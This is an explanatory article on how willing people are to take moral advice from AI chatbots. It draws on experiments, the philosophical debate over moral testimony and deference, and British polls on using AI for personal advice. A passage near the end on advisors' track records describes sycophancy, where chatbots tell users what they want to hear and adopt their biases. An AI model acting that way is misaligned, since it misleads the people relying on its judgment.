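# Public willingness to defer moral judgment to AI advisors

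## What it means to defer to an AI on a moral question

Moral deference means adopting a moral view because an advisor holds it, rather than because one sees why it is right. People have long deferred to parents, priests and friends. They can now also defer to large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that write the answers in products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Psychologists and philosophers study how willing people are to defer to LLMs, how much the advice influences them, and whether they should let it.

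Suppose someone promises an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would sell for $300 online, and asks a chatbot what to do. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used this dilemma in its experiments. The seller can respond to the chatbot's answer in several ways, only some of which count as deference.

The seller might want only facts, such as what similar laptops sell for or how much the website charges in fees. If the fees take up most of the extra $100, the dilemma nearly disappears. The seller has relied on the chatbot for facts but has drawn the moral conclusion alone.

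Suppose instead that the answer contains an argument, such as that keeping the promise will protect the uncle's trust. If the seller weighs this reason, finds it good and changes course because of it, the seller is attending to reasons. The advisor's character matters much less here, since, as Landes and colleagues point out, a good reason from a source one distrusts is still a good reason. Attending to reasons can still involve some deference, however. An argument that the uncle "will likely understand" rests on a guess about a man the chatbot has almost no information about, and a seller who accepts the guess has taken it on trust.

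A seller who defers wholly can give no reason for their judgment except the chatbot's recommendation. If the chatbot recommends keeping the promise, the seller concludes that keeping it is right, and would have concluded the opposite had the chatbot recommended the online buyer. A seller who defers partially treats the recommendation as one consideration among others. This seller already leaned towards the uncle, found the argument about trust fairly good, and gave some further weight to the chatbot's recommendation. Some philosophers reserve the word "deference" for cases where the advisor's word overrides everything else. Landes and colleagues use it more widely, for any case where the advisor's word gets considerable weight. Their usage suits the subject better, because most people have some opinion about a promise to an uncle before they ask.

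A person can also hand over the decision itself. The seller could let an AI agent with access to the marketplace account accept the $300 offer without ever forming a view on whether that was right. In their research review, *Advice from artificial intelligence*, Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024) distinguish AI that advises and leaves the decision to a person from AI that acts, with a middle case in which the AI acts unless a person overrides it. Habitually letting an AI or another person settle one's moral questions is called moral outsourcing.

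People who will consult an AI often refuse to let it act. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people in the United States and Britain to choose among three AI advisors for hypothetical tasks such as handling an apology, allocating a charity donation or screening job candidates. Participants rejected all three in 12% of choices about which to consult, 27% about which to let draft a message, and 38% about which to let act. The gap between consulting and acting is the more reliable comparison because those questions covered the same six tasks, while the drafting questions used different situations.

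The same experiment separated an advisor's verdict from its reasons. For example, a chatbot could tell the seller to keep the promise because a grateful uncle is useful to have, and the seller may like the verdict but find the reason shabby. Park and colleagues gave each participant a values questionnaire and built the advisors around the scores. When participants chose whom they would want to ask about a dilemma, they picked the advisor that argued from their own values for the opposite decision 40% of the time, the advisor that matched both their values and their decision 31% of the time, and the advisor that matched only their decision 29% of the time. The researchers inferred each participant's decision from the questionnaire and did not ask what the participant would actually have done. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that people only want an advisor who agrees with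 them.

### Dilemmas, advice and aversion

An artificial moral advisor is an AI system that people use for moral advice, or that was designed to give it. Researchers have tested these advisors on two kinds of dilemma. A sacrificial dilemma asks whether to harm one person to save several. The best-known example is the trolley problem. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. An everyday dilemma, such as the laptop case, is an ordinary conflict, often between one's own interest and someone else's. Landes and colleagues argue that people are far more likely to ask a chatbot about everyday dilemmas than sacrificial ones.

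Utilitarian advice favours whatever produces the best total outcome, while deontological advice favours keeping moral rules or duties even when breaking them would produce a better one. The two conflict in the trolley cases, and people's own answers shift between the versions. According to earlier research summarised by Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, many people accept the sacrifice at the switch but recoil from pushing the man.

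The laptop case is harder to classify. A deontologist would hold that the promise binds even if breaking it slightly increased total welfare. A utilitarian would have to weigh the uncle's disappointment against the online buyer's gain and the seller's $100, and could come down on either side. Advice to take the money because the seller could use it is self-interested rather than deontological or utilitarian, so Landes and colleagues sorted their advice into egoistic and altruistic. A finding about how people react to utilitarian advice on trolley problems therefore does not automatically apply to promises and laptops.

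Algorithm aversion means preferring a human to an algorithm even when the algorithm's output is equally good or identical. Simon Myers and Jim Everett found it in four preregistered studies of moral advice, with hypotheses and analysis fixed publicly before data collection. The more than 2,600 participants trusted human advisors more than AI ones that gave the same advice, according to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*. Evidence outside morality is mixed. Baines and colleagues describe forecasting experiments in which people gave more weight to an algorithm than to other humans. They also suggest that some apparent aversion is people preferring their own opinion to anybody else's.

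### Three meanings of willingness

Whether the seller counts as "willing" to take moral advice from an AI depends on how researchers measure willingness. They can ask in advance whether the seller would rather hear from a person or a computer, or show the seller some advice and ask how good or trustworthy it seems. They can also measure a change of judgment, usually by recording what the seller thinks about the promise before and after reading the advice. Alternatively, they can skip the first recording and compare groups that read opposite advice. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) used this last method, measuring the share of participants who found it right to sacrifice one person after reading ChatGPT's answer.

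Whether people say in advance that they would prefer human or AI advice is a poor guide to how they rate advice they have read. Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school publication, describes an experiment in which nearly 650 people in three groups considered an ethical dilemma. The first group said only whether they would rather get advice from a human or a computer, and 72% did not prefer the AI. The second group read one answer from each, with the sources marked, and chose the more useful one; 53% did not prefer the AI's answer. In the third group, which read the answers without knowing the sources, the figure was 46%. The first group could judge only from their idea of what a computer's moral advice would be like, though their preferences may help predict who will use a chatbot.

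Trust ratings do not show whether anyone's mind has changed. A person could distrust an AI advisor and still move towards its view. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports roughly this pattern in an experiment with 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human advisors more, but tended to adjust their judgments towards the AI's advice.

The seller could also admire the answer and then do what they would have done without it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity after a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, a chat with another participant, or no advice. Participants rated the AI advisor as much more rational and trustworthy than the human one, by close to a full standard deviation. Average donations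 were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advisor, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The study measured what people did, which is a step beyond what they judged to be right. Its comparison between advisors is also limited because, when the AI and human advisors named a sum, they named nearly the same one, about £36.

Myers and Everett found more trust in human advisors, while Maier and colleagues found more trust in the AI, but the two studies tested different things. Myers and Everett held the advice constant and varied the advisor. Maier and colleagues let each advisor write freely, and the AI averaged 525 words per conversation while the humans averaged 65. A rating of "AI advice" can therefore reflect the source, the text, or how much effort the advisor seems to have made.

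A measured change of judgment cannot substitute for the other two either. A seller whose judgment shifts ten points towards the online buyer may still sincerely say that nobody should take moral advice from a machine. And if a good argument caused the shift, it may not be deference.

### How far advice moves people

Psychologists have a standard measure for this, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) ÷ (advice − initial judgment)

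On a scale from 0 (certainly sell online) to 100 (certainly keep the promise), the seller in the laptop case might start at 70 and the chatbot's advice might be at 20. If the seller moves to 55 after reading the advice, the weight of advice is (55 − 70) ÷ (20 − 70), or −15 ÷ −50, which is 0.3. The seller has moved 30% of the way to the chatbot's position. Staying at 70 would give 0, and moving to 20 would give 1.

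The usual benchmark is that people move about 30% of the way towards advice on average (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024, *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*). The largest pooled estimate here is higher, at 39%. It comes from *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022), which combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people but could not rule out that selective publication had inflated the figure. When participants knew nothing in particular about the advisor's quality, they moved 35% of the way on questions with a correct answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones.

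The 55% figure is for "subjective" tasks such as stock forecasts and ratings of service providers, not moral questions. Nearly all of this research concerns numerical estimates, such as the distance between two cities or the number of coins in a jar. Bailey and colleagues did not cover choices between qualitatively different options, which is what the seller faces. The standard complaint that people take too little advice does not transfer easily to moral questions either, because it relies on the fact that averaging two independent estimates usually brings them closer to the true value. Estimation tasks cannot show whether a question about a promise to an uncle has a "true value" that two opinions could fall on either side of.

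The formula has quirks that matter more for moral questions than for coins in a jar:

- A chatbot normally recommends keeping the promise or breaking it, and does not give a number, so the researcher has to decide where on the scale the advice sits. Put it at 0 instead of 20 in the example and the same 15-point move gives 0.21.
- If the seller already agrees exactly with the advice, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined.
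- If the seller recoils and moves from 70 to 80, the result is negative. Researchers usually record that as zero, which, as Bailey and colleagues note, tilts the average towards finding that people take advice.
- An average of 0.3 could mean that everyone moved a little, or that three people in ten adopted the advice outright and seven ignored it. Love and colleagues describe earlier work in which responses did bunch at 0, 0.5 and 1. For anyone worried about moral deference, three people deferring wholly is a different finding from ten people deferring slightly.

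In a typical estimation task, the advisor gives only a number, so anyone who moves toward it is deferring almost by definition. A chatbot's answer about the laptop usually comes with arguments, so the same 0.3 could reflect deference, attention to reasons, or both. Many moral experiments also use a different measure, such as the share of people who switch sides, and a third of people switching sides is not the same as everyone moving a third of the way.

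### From purpose-built advisors to general chatbots

Proposals for machines that give moral advice predate chatbots. Those that Landes and colleagues cite go back to 1995, and one from 2001 would have had machines take over moral decisions altogether. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) proposed something more modest in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*. They started from the premise that people often fall short of their own standards because they lack time or information, as when someone who cares about recycling throws a cup in the wrong bin. Their advisor would take the user's moral criteria, gather the relevant facts, and rank the options by how well each one fits the criteria. Its advice would have the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this". To advise the laptop seller, it would first need to know how much the seller cares about keeping promises. The seller would rely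 on it for facts and for working out what follows, but would supply the values. For this reason, Giubilini and Savulescu thought such a device would respect people's autonomy and even strengthen it.

In 2021 researchers at the Allen Institute presented Ask Delphi, a prototype designed to model moral judgments. Most people today instead use general chatbots, which answer moral questions although nobody built them as moral advisors. The seller can get a verdict from one by describing the laptop and the uncle in two sentences, without stating any principles. The weighing of the promise against $100 then comes from the model, and a seller who simply accepts the answer has accepted a value judgment along with the facts.

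## Philosophers on taking moral views from someone else

Philosophers have debated moral deference since about 2000, mostly with human advisors in mind. Pessimists think there is something wrong with deferring to others on moral questions in particular, while optimists think it is no worse than deferring on anything else. Landes and colleagues introduce the debate with two examples. Most people who believe that matter has more than four phases believe it because physicists say so, and nobody thinks less of them for not checking. But believing that eating meat is wrong only because a friend says so seems odd, even if the friend is wise and happens to be right.

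The dispute concerns what Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls pure moral testimony, a moral claim that comes with no reasons attached, such as "it is wrong to eat animals". Nobody objects to trusting a friend on whether animals can suffer, or to hearing the friend's arguments and judging them. The difficulty is explaining why one shouldn't also take the friend's word for the conclusion, if the friend knows the answer and one could learn it by listening. Hills thinks that denying the existence of moral knowledge doesn't solve the problem. If there were no moral truths, the sensible response would be to stop making moral judgments altogether, but people who refuse to defer still make them because they think it important to make up their own minds.

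Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, distinguishes several kinds of deference. Someone who gives up meat because a scientist knows more about which animals can suffer is deferring about a fact. Someone unsure whether to lie to their parents might let a priest judge whether honesty or honouring one's parents matters more in this case, knowing that he shares both values. Howell calls this derivative deference, because the verdict still comes from the asker's own values. In foundational deference, the most troubling kind, the asker takes on a value they did not hold before. The advisor that Giubilini and Savulescu proposed would have required only derivative deference. A general chatbot's verdict may or may not fit the asker's values, and the asker cannot easily tell.

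### Understanding and the right reasons

Hills's own explanation is that deference gives people knowledge without understanding. On her account, understanding why a moral claim is true consists of six abilities. Suppose the laptop seller ought to keep the promise because the uncle is relying on it. A seller who understands this can follow someone else's explanation and give it in their own words. They can work out the verdict from the reason and the reason from the verdict, and can do both in a similar case, for example if the uncle turns out to have bought another laptop last week. A seller who knows only that the chatbot said "keep the promise" has to ask again about the new case.

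Understanding also affects how much credit an action deserves. Hills uses Kant's example of two shopkeepers who give their customers the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Only the first shopkeeper's action has moral worth, which means doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Hills then considers a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him to. He may mean well, but the reasons that make honesty right played no direct part in his choice, so she thinks his action is right but lacks moral worth.

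Howell thinks this last step is a mistake. He imagines two people who learn from a priest that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said that lying is wrong. Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong, which she learned from the priest. Howell sees no fault in Sally's reason, since it is about lying and not about the priest. The disagreement is about whether "it is wrong" can itself be the right kind of reason. Hills thinks a worthy action has to respond to whatever makes lying wrong, and the priest told Sally nothing about that.

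Some philosophers doubt that moral testimony leaves people without understanding. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, points out that an advisor can say an action is wrong because it is cruel, so the listener learns the reason along with the verdict. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* likewise argues that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when it is cooperative and not mainly deferential. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, replies that someone who has grasped the reasons no longer believes on the advisor's say-so. If the advisor later changed their mind, the listener would not have to follow. This seems right, and it means that Hills's argument applies only to people who accept a chatbot's verdict without considering the reasons, not to people who ask for its reasons and think them over.

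Even for them, the argument proves less than it first seems to. A philosopher's blog post, *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), grants that testimony gives us knowledge at best, but says that relying on it can be less than ideal without being bad, and that ignoring reliable testimony would not obviously bring anyone closer to understanding. Hills allows for exceptions. She says that a temperate person would have one glass of wine, but that people who cannot stop at one should not try to do the same. Similarly, some people should practise judging for themselves, while others do better to find someone who can tell them what to do.

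### Google Morals

Howell relies on Google Maps to get around New York and sees nothing wrong with that. He then imagines an app called Google Morals, which answers questions such as whether to eat a steak or whether to push a man in front of a trolley. Many people, Howell included, feel that there would be something wrong with using it, and he thinks they would feel this even if everyone knew the app was reliable. If he is right, doubts about its accuracy cannot fully explain the feeling.

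Distrust of the advisor's motives also cannot explain why moral deference seems strange. Howell imagines having amnesia and discovering that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie. He should probably believe it again. If he had also lost his moral views and discovered that he used to think abortion wrong, readopting the view on that basis would seem strange, although he has no reason to suspect his former self of lying.

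Howell doesn't think missing understanding is the whole problem with moral deference either. One of his characters, Urkel, has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions, so he asks the app whether causing unnecessary pain is bad. He can then derive and defend everything that follows from the answer. Another character, Ursula, is poor at explaining her judgments but reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. Ursula seems to have something admirable that Urkel lacks, yet by Hills's test Urkel is the one who understands. One possible response is to change the test. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's account cannot explain why first-hand experience matters so much for acquiring it. On that view, Ursula would probably count as having moral understanding.

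Howell argues that Urkel's belief has no connection to the rest of his character. A generous person believes in giving, is inclined to give, and feels no pang of loss afterwards. The belief, the feeling and the habit reinforce one another. A belief taken from an app comes without the feeling or the habit. People can accept a critic's word that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera without wanting to hear it, and they can accept that suffering is wrong without caring about it. People who defer will also struggle to notice when the new belief conflicts with their other beliefs, because they don't know what supports it. Howell still thinks that someone who cannot find the answer any other way often should defer, and that what they then do need not be wrong. He claims only that it would have been better to reach the belief without deferring.

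Hills replies that other ways of forming moral beliefs have the same defects. People may "just see" that stem cell research is all right without connecting this to anything else they think, or see that helping the needy is right without caring much. A belief that someone accepts on trust may also fit their other views well, and they can integrate it further later. This reply works well for a person who asks for advice once, but less well for Howell's character Gary, who distrusts his own intuitions and looks up every moral question he meets. Gary wants to do the right thing and is good at finding out what it is, but he never draws on whatever honesty or generosity he has.

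### Moral experts and the moral community

Anyone can check a weather forecaster by looking out of the window the next day. Sarah McGrath, in a passage that Sliwa quotes, argues that there is no similar check on moral judgment. Anyone who wants to know whether someone else answers controversial moral questions correctly has to work out the answers through their own moral reasoning. This makes moral experts hard to identify, even if they exist.

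Sliwa answers that this test would also rule out most other experts. A patient can't check a doctor's competence by asking about controversial questions in medicine, since other doctors don't know the answers either. Nobody can check another person's eyesight without using their own senses, or another person's mathematics without doing some themselves or trusting somebody who has. In practice, people need only a reason to think that an advisor is reliable on the question at hand, and they often have one. They may have seen a friend judge well before, or somebody they trust may have recommended the friend. Howell adds that people can check an advisor's record on matters that they can judge well themselves, and then rely on that advisor for matters that they can't.

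Sliwa also argues that the lack of an independent check is no reason to prefer one's own judgment, which cannot be independently checked either. This is true, but it does not favour deference. If neither the seller nor the friend can show that they judge better, they are equals as far as anyone can tell, and the seller has no reason to adopt the friend's opinion instead of their own. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the whole puzzle this way. Moral deference looks suspicious because it is usually deference to a peer, someone no better placed to know, and that is suspicious on any subject. An optimist therefore has to show that the advisor judges better than the person asking, at least on the question at hand.

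Fileva thinks all these explanations are misdirected because they consider only one believer at a time. Many people feel strongly that one should not push the man off the footbridge but cannot say what makes this different from diverting the trolley. Few philosophers object to their relying on that feeling, so a lack of understanding cannot be what makes deference seem wrong. A lack of emotion cannot explain it either, because a person can judge a disaster in a distant country to be terrible without being distraught about it. Unlike these people, someone who defers relies on another person's understanding or feelings instead of their own.

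To explain why that should matter, Fileva compares morality with politics. Western societies, at least, treat moral questions as a shared project that every competent adult has a duty to contribute to. People leave chemistry to chemists because polling everybody would not improve it, but they expect to do better on moral questions if everyone thinks for themselves and speaks up when something seems wrong. They therefore discourage one another from saying things like "I believe the war is just because Beth told me that it is". Asking a friend to do one's moral reasoning needs an excuse, unlike asking a friend to work out the tip. Fileva accepts that people often have a good excuse, for instance when the stakes are high and the friend is more likely to be right.

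If Fileva is right, unease about deference is partly a Western attitude. Some religious communities expect believers to consult a holy book, and some traditional moralities expect people to follow sages or elders. Fileva still prefers the Western arrangement, partly because an authority may turn out to be selfish, or wise but not wise enough to take in every perspective. This argument concerns a general practice. One seller who takes a chatbot's word about one laptop deprives the community of very little, and the argument becomes stronger only as more people do the same.

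Pessimists also object that moral deference is inauthentic, an argument Landes and colleagues attribute to Brick (2024), in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*. On this view, a seller who keeps the promise on somebody else's word is not acting on their own conviction. Fileva, responding to a similar account by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, objects that authenticity matters little until people have met their obligations to others. If systematic deference gave someone the best chance of getting moral questions right, it would be strange to refuse to defer for the sake of being true to oneself.

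### The risk to other people

If the seller misjudges the promise, the uncle suffers for it. Enoch (2014), in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, builds the best-known argument for deference on this kind of concern. Its premise, stated in the abstract, is that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, at least when other things are equal. It follows that deferring to a moral expert is sometimes admirable and sometimes required.

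Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose the seller gets questions of this kind right 70% of the time and a friend gets them right 85% of the time. Over 200 questions, the seller would make 60 mistakes alone and 30 by always deferring, so deference halves the risk to other people. All of the gain comes from cases where the two disagree. If each question has two possible answers and their errors are independent, they will disagree 72 times, and the friend will be right in 51 of those cases and the seller in 21. A seller who always defers therefore gives up a correct judgment 21 times, which may be hard to accept each time, but avoids 51 mistakes, for a net gain of 30 correct answers.

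This conclusion depends heavily on other things being equal. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If the friend's mistakes were on average more than twice as harmful as the seller's, deferring would do more harm in total despite halving the number of mistakes. The calculation also takes the two percentages as given, and McGrath's problem applies here because the seller has no obvious way to find them out. If both were really 70%, deferring would gain nothing.

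In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson (2014) denies that moral recklessness is a distinct wrong. Weatherson argues that people who set out to avoid it would need an unpleasant kind of motivation, which the philosopher Michael Smith calls "moral fetishism". Roughly, they would care about doing what is right as such, when they ought to care about the uncle. This objection has some force against Gary but less against the seller, who may ask a friend for help because the uncle matters to them and they aren't sure what would wrong him. In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen, otherwise a moderate pessimist, agrees with Enoch that refusing to defer to someone one reasonably thinks is better placed can be reckless.

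Enoch accepts that moral deference seems fishy. His explanation is that people expect a moral judgment to come with emotions about the particular features that make an act right or wrong. Someone who learns from a friend that a policy is unjust can be angry that it is unjust, but not about what makes it unjust. This is close to Howell's view, but Enoch thinks the duty to avoid wrongdoing can outweigh the missing emotion. When the possible wrong is serious, it is hard to see how Howell could disagree, since he also thinks that someone who would otherwise be likely to do wrong should usually defer.

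### Ordinary moral advice

Sliwa's defence relies on how common moral advice is. In one of her cases, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's richer parents to pay more than Sara's. In another, a journalist about to travel to a conflict zone wonders whether giving her family evasive answers would be lying. In both cases, they ask a friend whose judgment they trust. Nobody finds this disturbing, and Sliwa argues that it is often what they should do.

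Sliwa gives two reasons why a friend might judge better. Unlike their friend, Tom and Sara will have to cover any shortfall themselves, so they have an interest in concluding that the request is fair. The friend may also be more skilled. Sliwa compares applying a moral concept to reading an X-ray, which takes practice on many examples. Someone who grew up with many siblings may have had more practice at spotting unfairness, and a student from a minority group may be better at telling whether a joke is racist or merely distasteful.

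Hills had tried to distinguish such cases from moral testimony, arguing that people use advice to guide their own reflection but simply believe testimony they trust. Sliwa finds this distinction hard to draw, because even ordinary testimony requires some reflection. A patient whose trusted doctor prescribes a spoonful of cyanide for a headache should think again before taking it. Further reflection on moral advice can also be a mistake. If self-interest was distorting Tom and Sara's judgment before they asked, it can distort how they assess the answer, and they may talk themselves out of good advice. The same applies to the laptop seller, who has $100 at stake.

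Sliwa gives several explanations for why some cases of moral testimony seem disturbing. In one case, Sam sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether saving the child is worth ruining an expensive suit. Sliwa thinks this is disturbing because Sam didn't already know the answer. Given that he didn't, phoning was the best thing he could do. Relying on the friend who says that eating meat is wrong is a problem for a different reason. Thoughtful people disagree about meat, and another friend might have said the opposite, so one friend's word can't settle the question. One expert's word likewise couldn't settle whether a painting is a Monet if other experts disagreed. In other cases, the person wants somebody to blame if things go badly, which would be just as objectionable if the question were about laboratory work.

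Fileva suspects that this leaves Sliwa with very little to defend. If deferring on an obvious question reveals a defect in the person, and deferring on a controversial one is unreliable, there may be no questions left to defer on. But some questions are neither obvious nor the subject of a long public controversy, such as whether to ask Tom's parents for more money. That question is hard for Tom and Sara because their own money is involved, but a disinterested friend may find it fairly easy. Many everyday dilemmas that people might bring to a chatbot are like this.

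Knutzen suggests that both sides have focused too much on how people acquire moral beliefs and too little on how they keep them. If someone learns about arctic foxes in Kamchatka from a friend and can cite only that friend 20 years later, nothing has gone wrong. But if the friend said that hunting the foxes to extinction would be wrong, it does seem disappointing for the friend's word to be the only support for that belief 20 years later. Knutzen argues that people may take a moral view on trust in urgent cases, but should later think it through if they can. This view is consistent with Enoch's and Sliwa's best examples, nearly all of which involve asking once, and it explains why Gary, who never stops asking, still seems to be doing something wrong.

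### Do other people share the intuition?

Much of this literature starts from the feeling that moral testimony is odd, and for years philosophers relied on their own reactions as evidence of this. Andow (2019), in *Why don't we trust moral testimony?*, tested the feeling empirically and confirmed that people think differently about moral and descriptive testimony. The study also examined possible reasons, including beliefs about whether moral facts exist and about how much people lie or disagree about morality. Landes and colleagues cite Andow's work and Brick's as evidence that participants in experiments, like philosophers, generally see relying entirely on other people's moral advice as problematic.

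These findings support the pessimists a little, because they make it less likely that only people with philosophy degrees feel the unease. They do not show that the unease is justified. Fileva's explanation, for example, would predict the same result among Western participants and a weaker one in communities that encourage deference. People can also disapprove of moral deference in general and still regularly ask a sister what to do.

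### When the advisor is a language model

Howell's main example was already an app, so most of these arguments apply to LLMs without much adjustment. Landes and colleagues add a further objection to LLMs, taken from Hicks and colleagues (2024). Hicks and colleagues argue that LLMs are bullshitters, in that they produce text without regard for the truth, whereas a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. An LLM produces text according to statistical likelihoods in language, so its advice does not come from a commitment to truth or to any other value. When a friend says "keep the promise", one reason to listen is that the friend is trying to get it right. Landes and colleagues think an LLM offers no comparable reason, so deferring to one is particularly inappropriate.

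Landes and colleagues reply that the objection does not apply to a seller who attends to the chatbot's reasons, since a good reason is good whatever its source. This reply works for any single reason, but less well for a set of reasons. If the chatbot lists four good reasons to sell online and leaves out the best reason not to, the seller can weigh all four correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. A seller who assumes that nothing important is missing is trusting the chatbot, so its indifference to truth matters again.

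The objection that AI advisors do not care about the truth is incomplete as an argument against deference itself. Google Maps does not care about the truth either, and people reasonably rely on it because it usually gets them where they are going. A human advisor's wish to get things right is valuable largely as a sign of reliability, and other signs, most obviously a track record, could take its place.

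A moral track record is harder to establish than it sounds. Suppose the seller, who is right about hard questions 70% of the time, tests some advisors by counting how often each one agrees with the seller's own verdict. If every question has two possible answers and the first three advisors' errors are independent of the seller's, the results will look like this:

| Advisor | How often the advisor is right | How often the advisor agrees with the seller |
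|---|---|---|
| No better than the seller | 70% | 58% |
| Better than the seller | 85% | 64% |
| Always right | 100% | 70% |
| Repeats the seller's own view | 70% | 100% |

If people judge an advisor by how often it agrees with them, a perfect advisor can score worse than one that only repeats their views. This is a practical concern with LLMs because they tend to tell users what they want to hear, which is known as sycophancy. Sycophancy also weakens one of Sliwa's reasons for seeking advice. A chatbot has no stake in the $100, but a sycophantic one may adopt the seller's bias.

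The seller could avoid the problem by using only questions whose answers are beyond doubt, such as whether Sam should save the drowning child. Those questions would expose a terrible advisor, but every competent one would pass, and the seller would still not know which to trust on a hard question. Howell's suggestion of extending a record from familiar matters to unfamiliar ones requires some reason to think that good judgment carries over. Long acquaintance may provide that reason for a friend, but somebody has to test whether an LLM's good judgment carries over.

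Howell's other suggestion is more promising. People trust scientists without checking their records because they trust institutions that are better placed to check. Researchers could similarly test a model on many everyday dilemmas, using judges who have relevant experience and nothing to gain from the answer. The results could justify some trust on questions where such judges largely agree. They would help least with questions like whether to eat meat, where a model's score would depend on who the judges were. Sliwa would advise against relying on any single source for those questions. Users may not wait for such evidence, since Landes and colleagues found that a chatbot's past performance did not affect how persuasive its moral advice was.

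A good track record would meet McGrath's objection and greatly weaken the one about indifference to truth. It would not meet Howell's, because his argument assumes an app that could be known to be reliable. If the online buyer wants a reply tonight, a seller with good reason to trust the chatbot can reasonably take its word and keep the promise. But if the seller still can't give any other reason for keeping promises years later, something has gone wrong by Knutzen's standard, however accurate the chatbot was.

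## How many people ask AI for moral guidance

Most polls on the subject cover "personal" advice in general, which can include advice about a rash, a pay rise or a first date as well as moral questions, such as whether to keep a promise to an uncle. The results therefore do not count moral questions separately, and they vary a lot with what each pollster treated as personal.

### Polls on personal advice

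Four British polls from 2025 and 2026 illustrate the problem. For *Public opinion towards AI* (2025), Ipsos showed 2,189 adults aged 16 to 75 a list of uses and asked which, if any, they had ever used AI tools for. The research firm Opinium surveyed 2,000 adults for the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, according to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) describes a poll by Uswitch, a price-comparison service. The fourth poll comes from *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026) by AdviceUK, whose members are organisations that advise the public.

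| Poll | Date | Kind of advice | Share of adults who use or have used AI for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | July 2025 | Personal problems or issues | 18% |
| Uswitch | August 2026 | Anything personal, most often health, money or career | 43% |
| AdviceUK | September 2026 | Problems such as money, benefits, housing or legal issues | 35% |
| Social Market Foundation | October 2026 | Personal or relationship matters | 21% |

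Uswitch and the Social Market Foundation published their figures within three months of each other, so the gap between 43% and 21% probably reflects differences in the questions more than any change in behaviour. For the same reason, the rise from 18% to 21% is weak evidence of growth. Use differs more clearly by age. In the Opinium survey, 42% of Generation Z adults used chatbots for personal guidance, twice the overall rate.

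An unknown share of each figure is moral questions. The laptop seller might tick "personal problems", "money", or nothing at all, because they thought the conversation was about a laptop. People can also get moral advice without asking for it. Someone who wants help wording a message to the uncle may get a suggestion to offer him the laptop first, but would tell a pollster that they had used AI for writing. These polls could therefore overstate how many people deliberately ask moral questions and understate how many get moral advice.

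Records of real conversations would include the message to the uncle, which a survey would miss. Someone would still have to decide which conversations count as moral, and a small change in that rule could greatly change the total. A company's logs also cover only its own users, and they end when the user closes the window, so an analyst could see the seller thank the chatbot for its advice without learning who got the laptop.

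Polls on emotional support give even less consistent results. The Collective Intelligence Project surveyed just over a thousand people from 70 countries, an average of about 15 per country, which is too few to represent any of them. It found that 42.8% used AI at least weekly for emotional support, according to Patheos' *Much of the World Puts Its Trust in AI*. Cambridge's Bennett School (2025) describes a British survey of 750 people in which nearly 1 in 20 relied on AI for emotional support. Some of the difference may be due to wording, since "relying" is stronger than "using". Neither figure measures moral guidance, although someone upset about a quarrel may well ask AI whether they were in the wrong.

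### How much authority people give the answers

In the Opinium survey, 54% of people who ask a chatbot for personal advice found it more helpful than their friends and family, and another 30% found the two equally helpful. Those who found the chatbot more helpful make up about 11% of all adults. The 54% is probably inflated, because people who found the advice useless are likely to have stopped asking.

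A chatbot can be more helpful than a sister without having better judgment. Uswitch found that 17% of British adults had told an AI something they had never told another person. Their most common reasons were that it is always available, is private and won't judge them. These are good reasons to talk to a chatbot, but they aren't evidence that its advice is right.

Uswitch also came closer to measuring reliance, finding that 18% of UK adults had acted on a chatbot's personal advice without a second opinion. That works out to about four in ten of the adults who had asked for such advice. Among all of Generation Z, 40% had acted this way. But acting without a second opinion isn't necessarily moral deference. Most of the advice was about health, money or careers, where people may have relied on the chatbot mainly for facts.

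AdviceUK asked people what they would do if an AI tool contradicted a free, independent advice service. Of those polled, 47% would follow the service, 12% would follow the AI, and 41% chose neither. In the same poll, 81% agreed that AI cannot replace a human adviser for complex or sensitive problems. AdviceUK has an interest in this result because its members employ such advisers. The poll also compared AI with trained specialists on subjects such as housing benefit, so people who preferred the specialist might still trust a chatbot over a friend.

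In the Bennett School survey, about one in five respondents had at least once taken a chatbot's relationship or dating advice over that of a therapist or trusted friend. This is hard to reconcile with the Ipsos poll from three months earlier, in which only 7% of a much larger sample had ever used AI for advice about romance. "Relationship" is broader than "romance", but probably not by enough to explain the difference, and the Ipsos figure seems more reliable.

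Other trust figures measure moral deference even less directly. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* reports that two thirds of respondents trust LLMs for information about health, but that is trust on matters of fact. Boulware (2026), in *Survey*, reports that one in three Americans trust AI as much as a pastor, but this could include people who trust neither.

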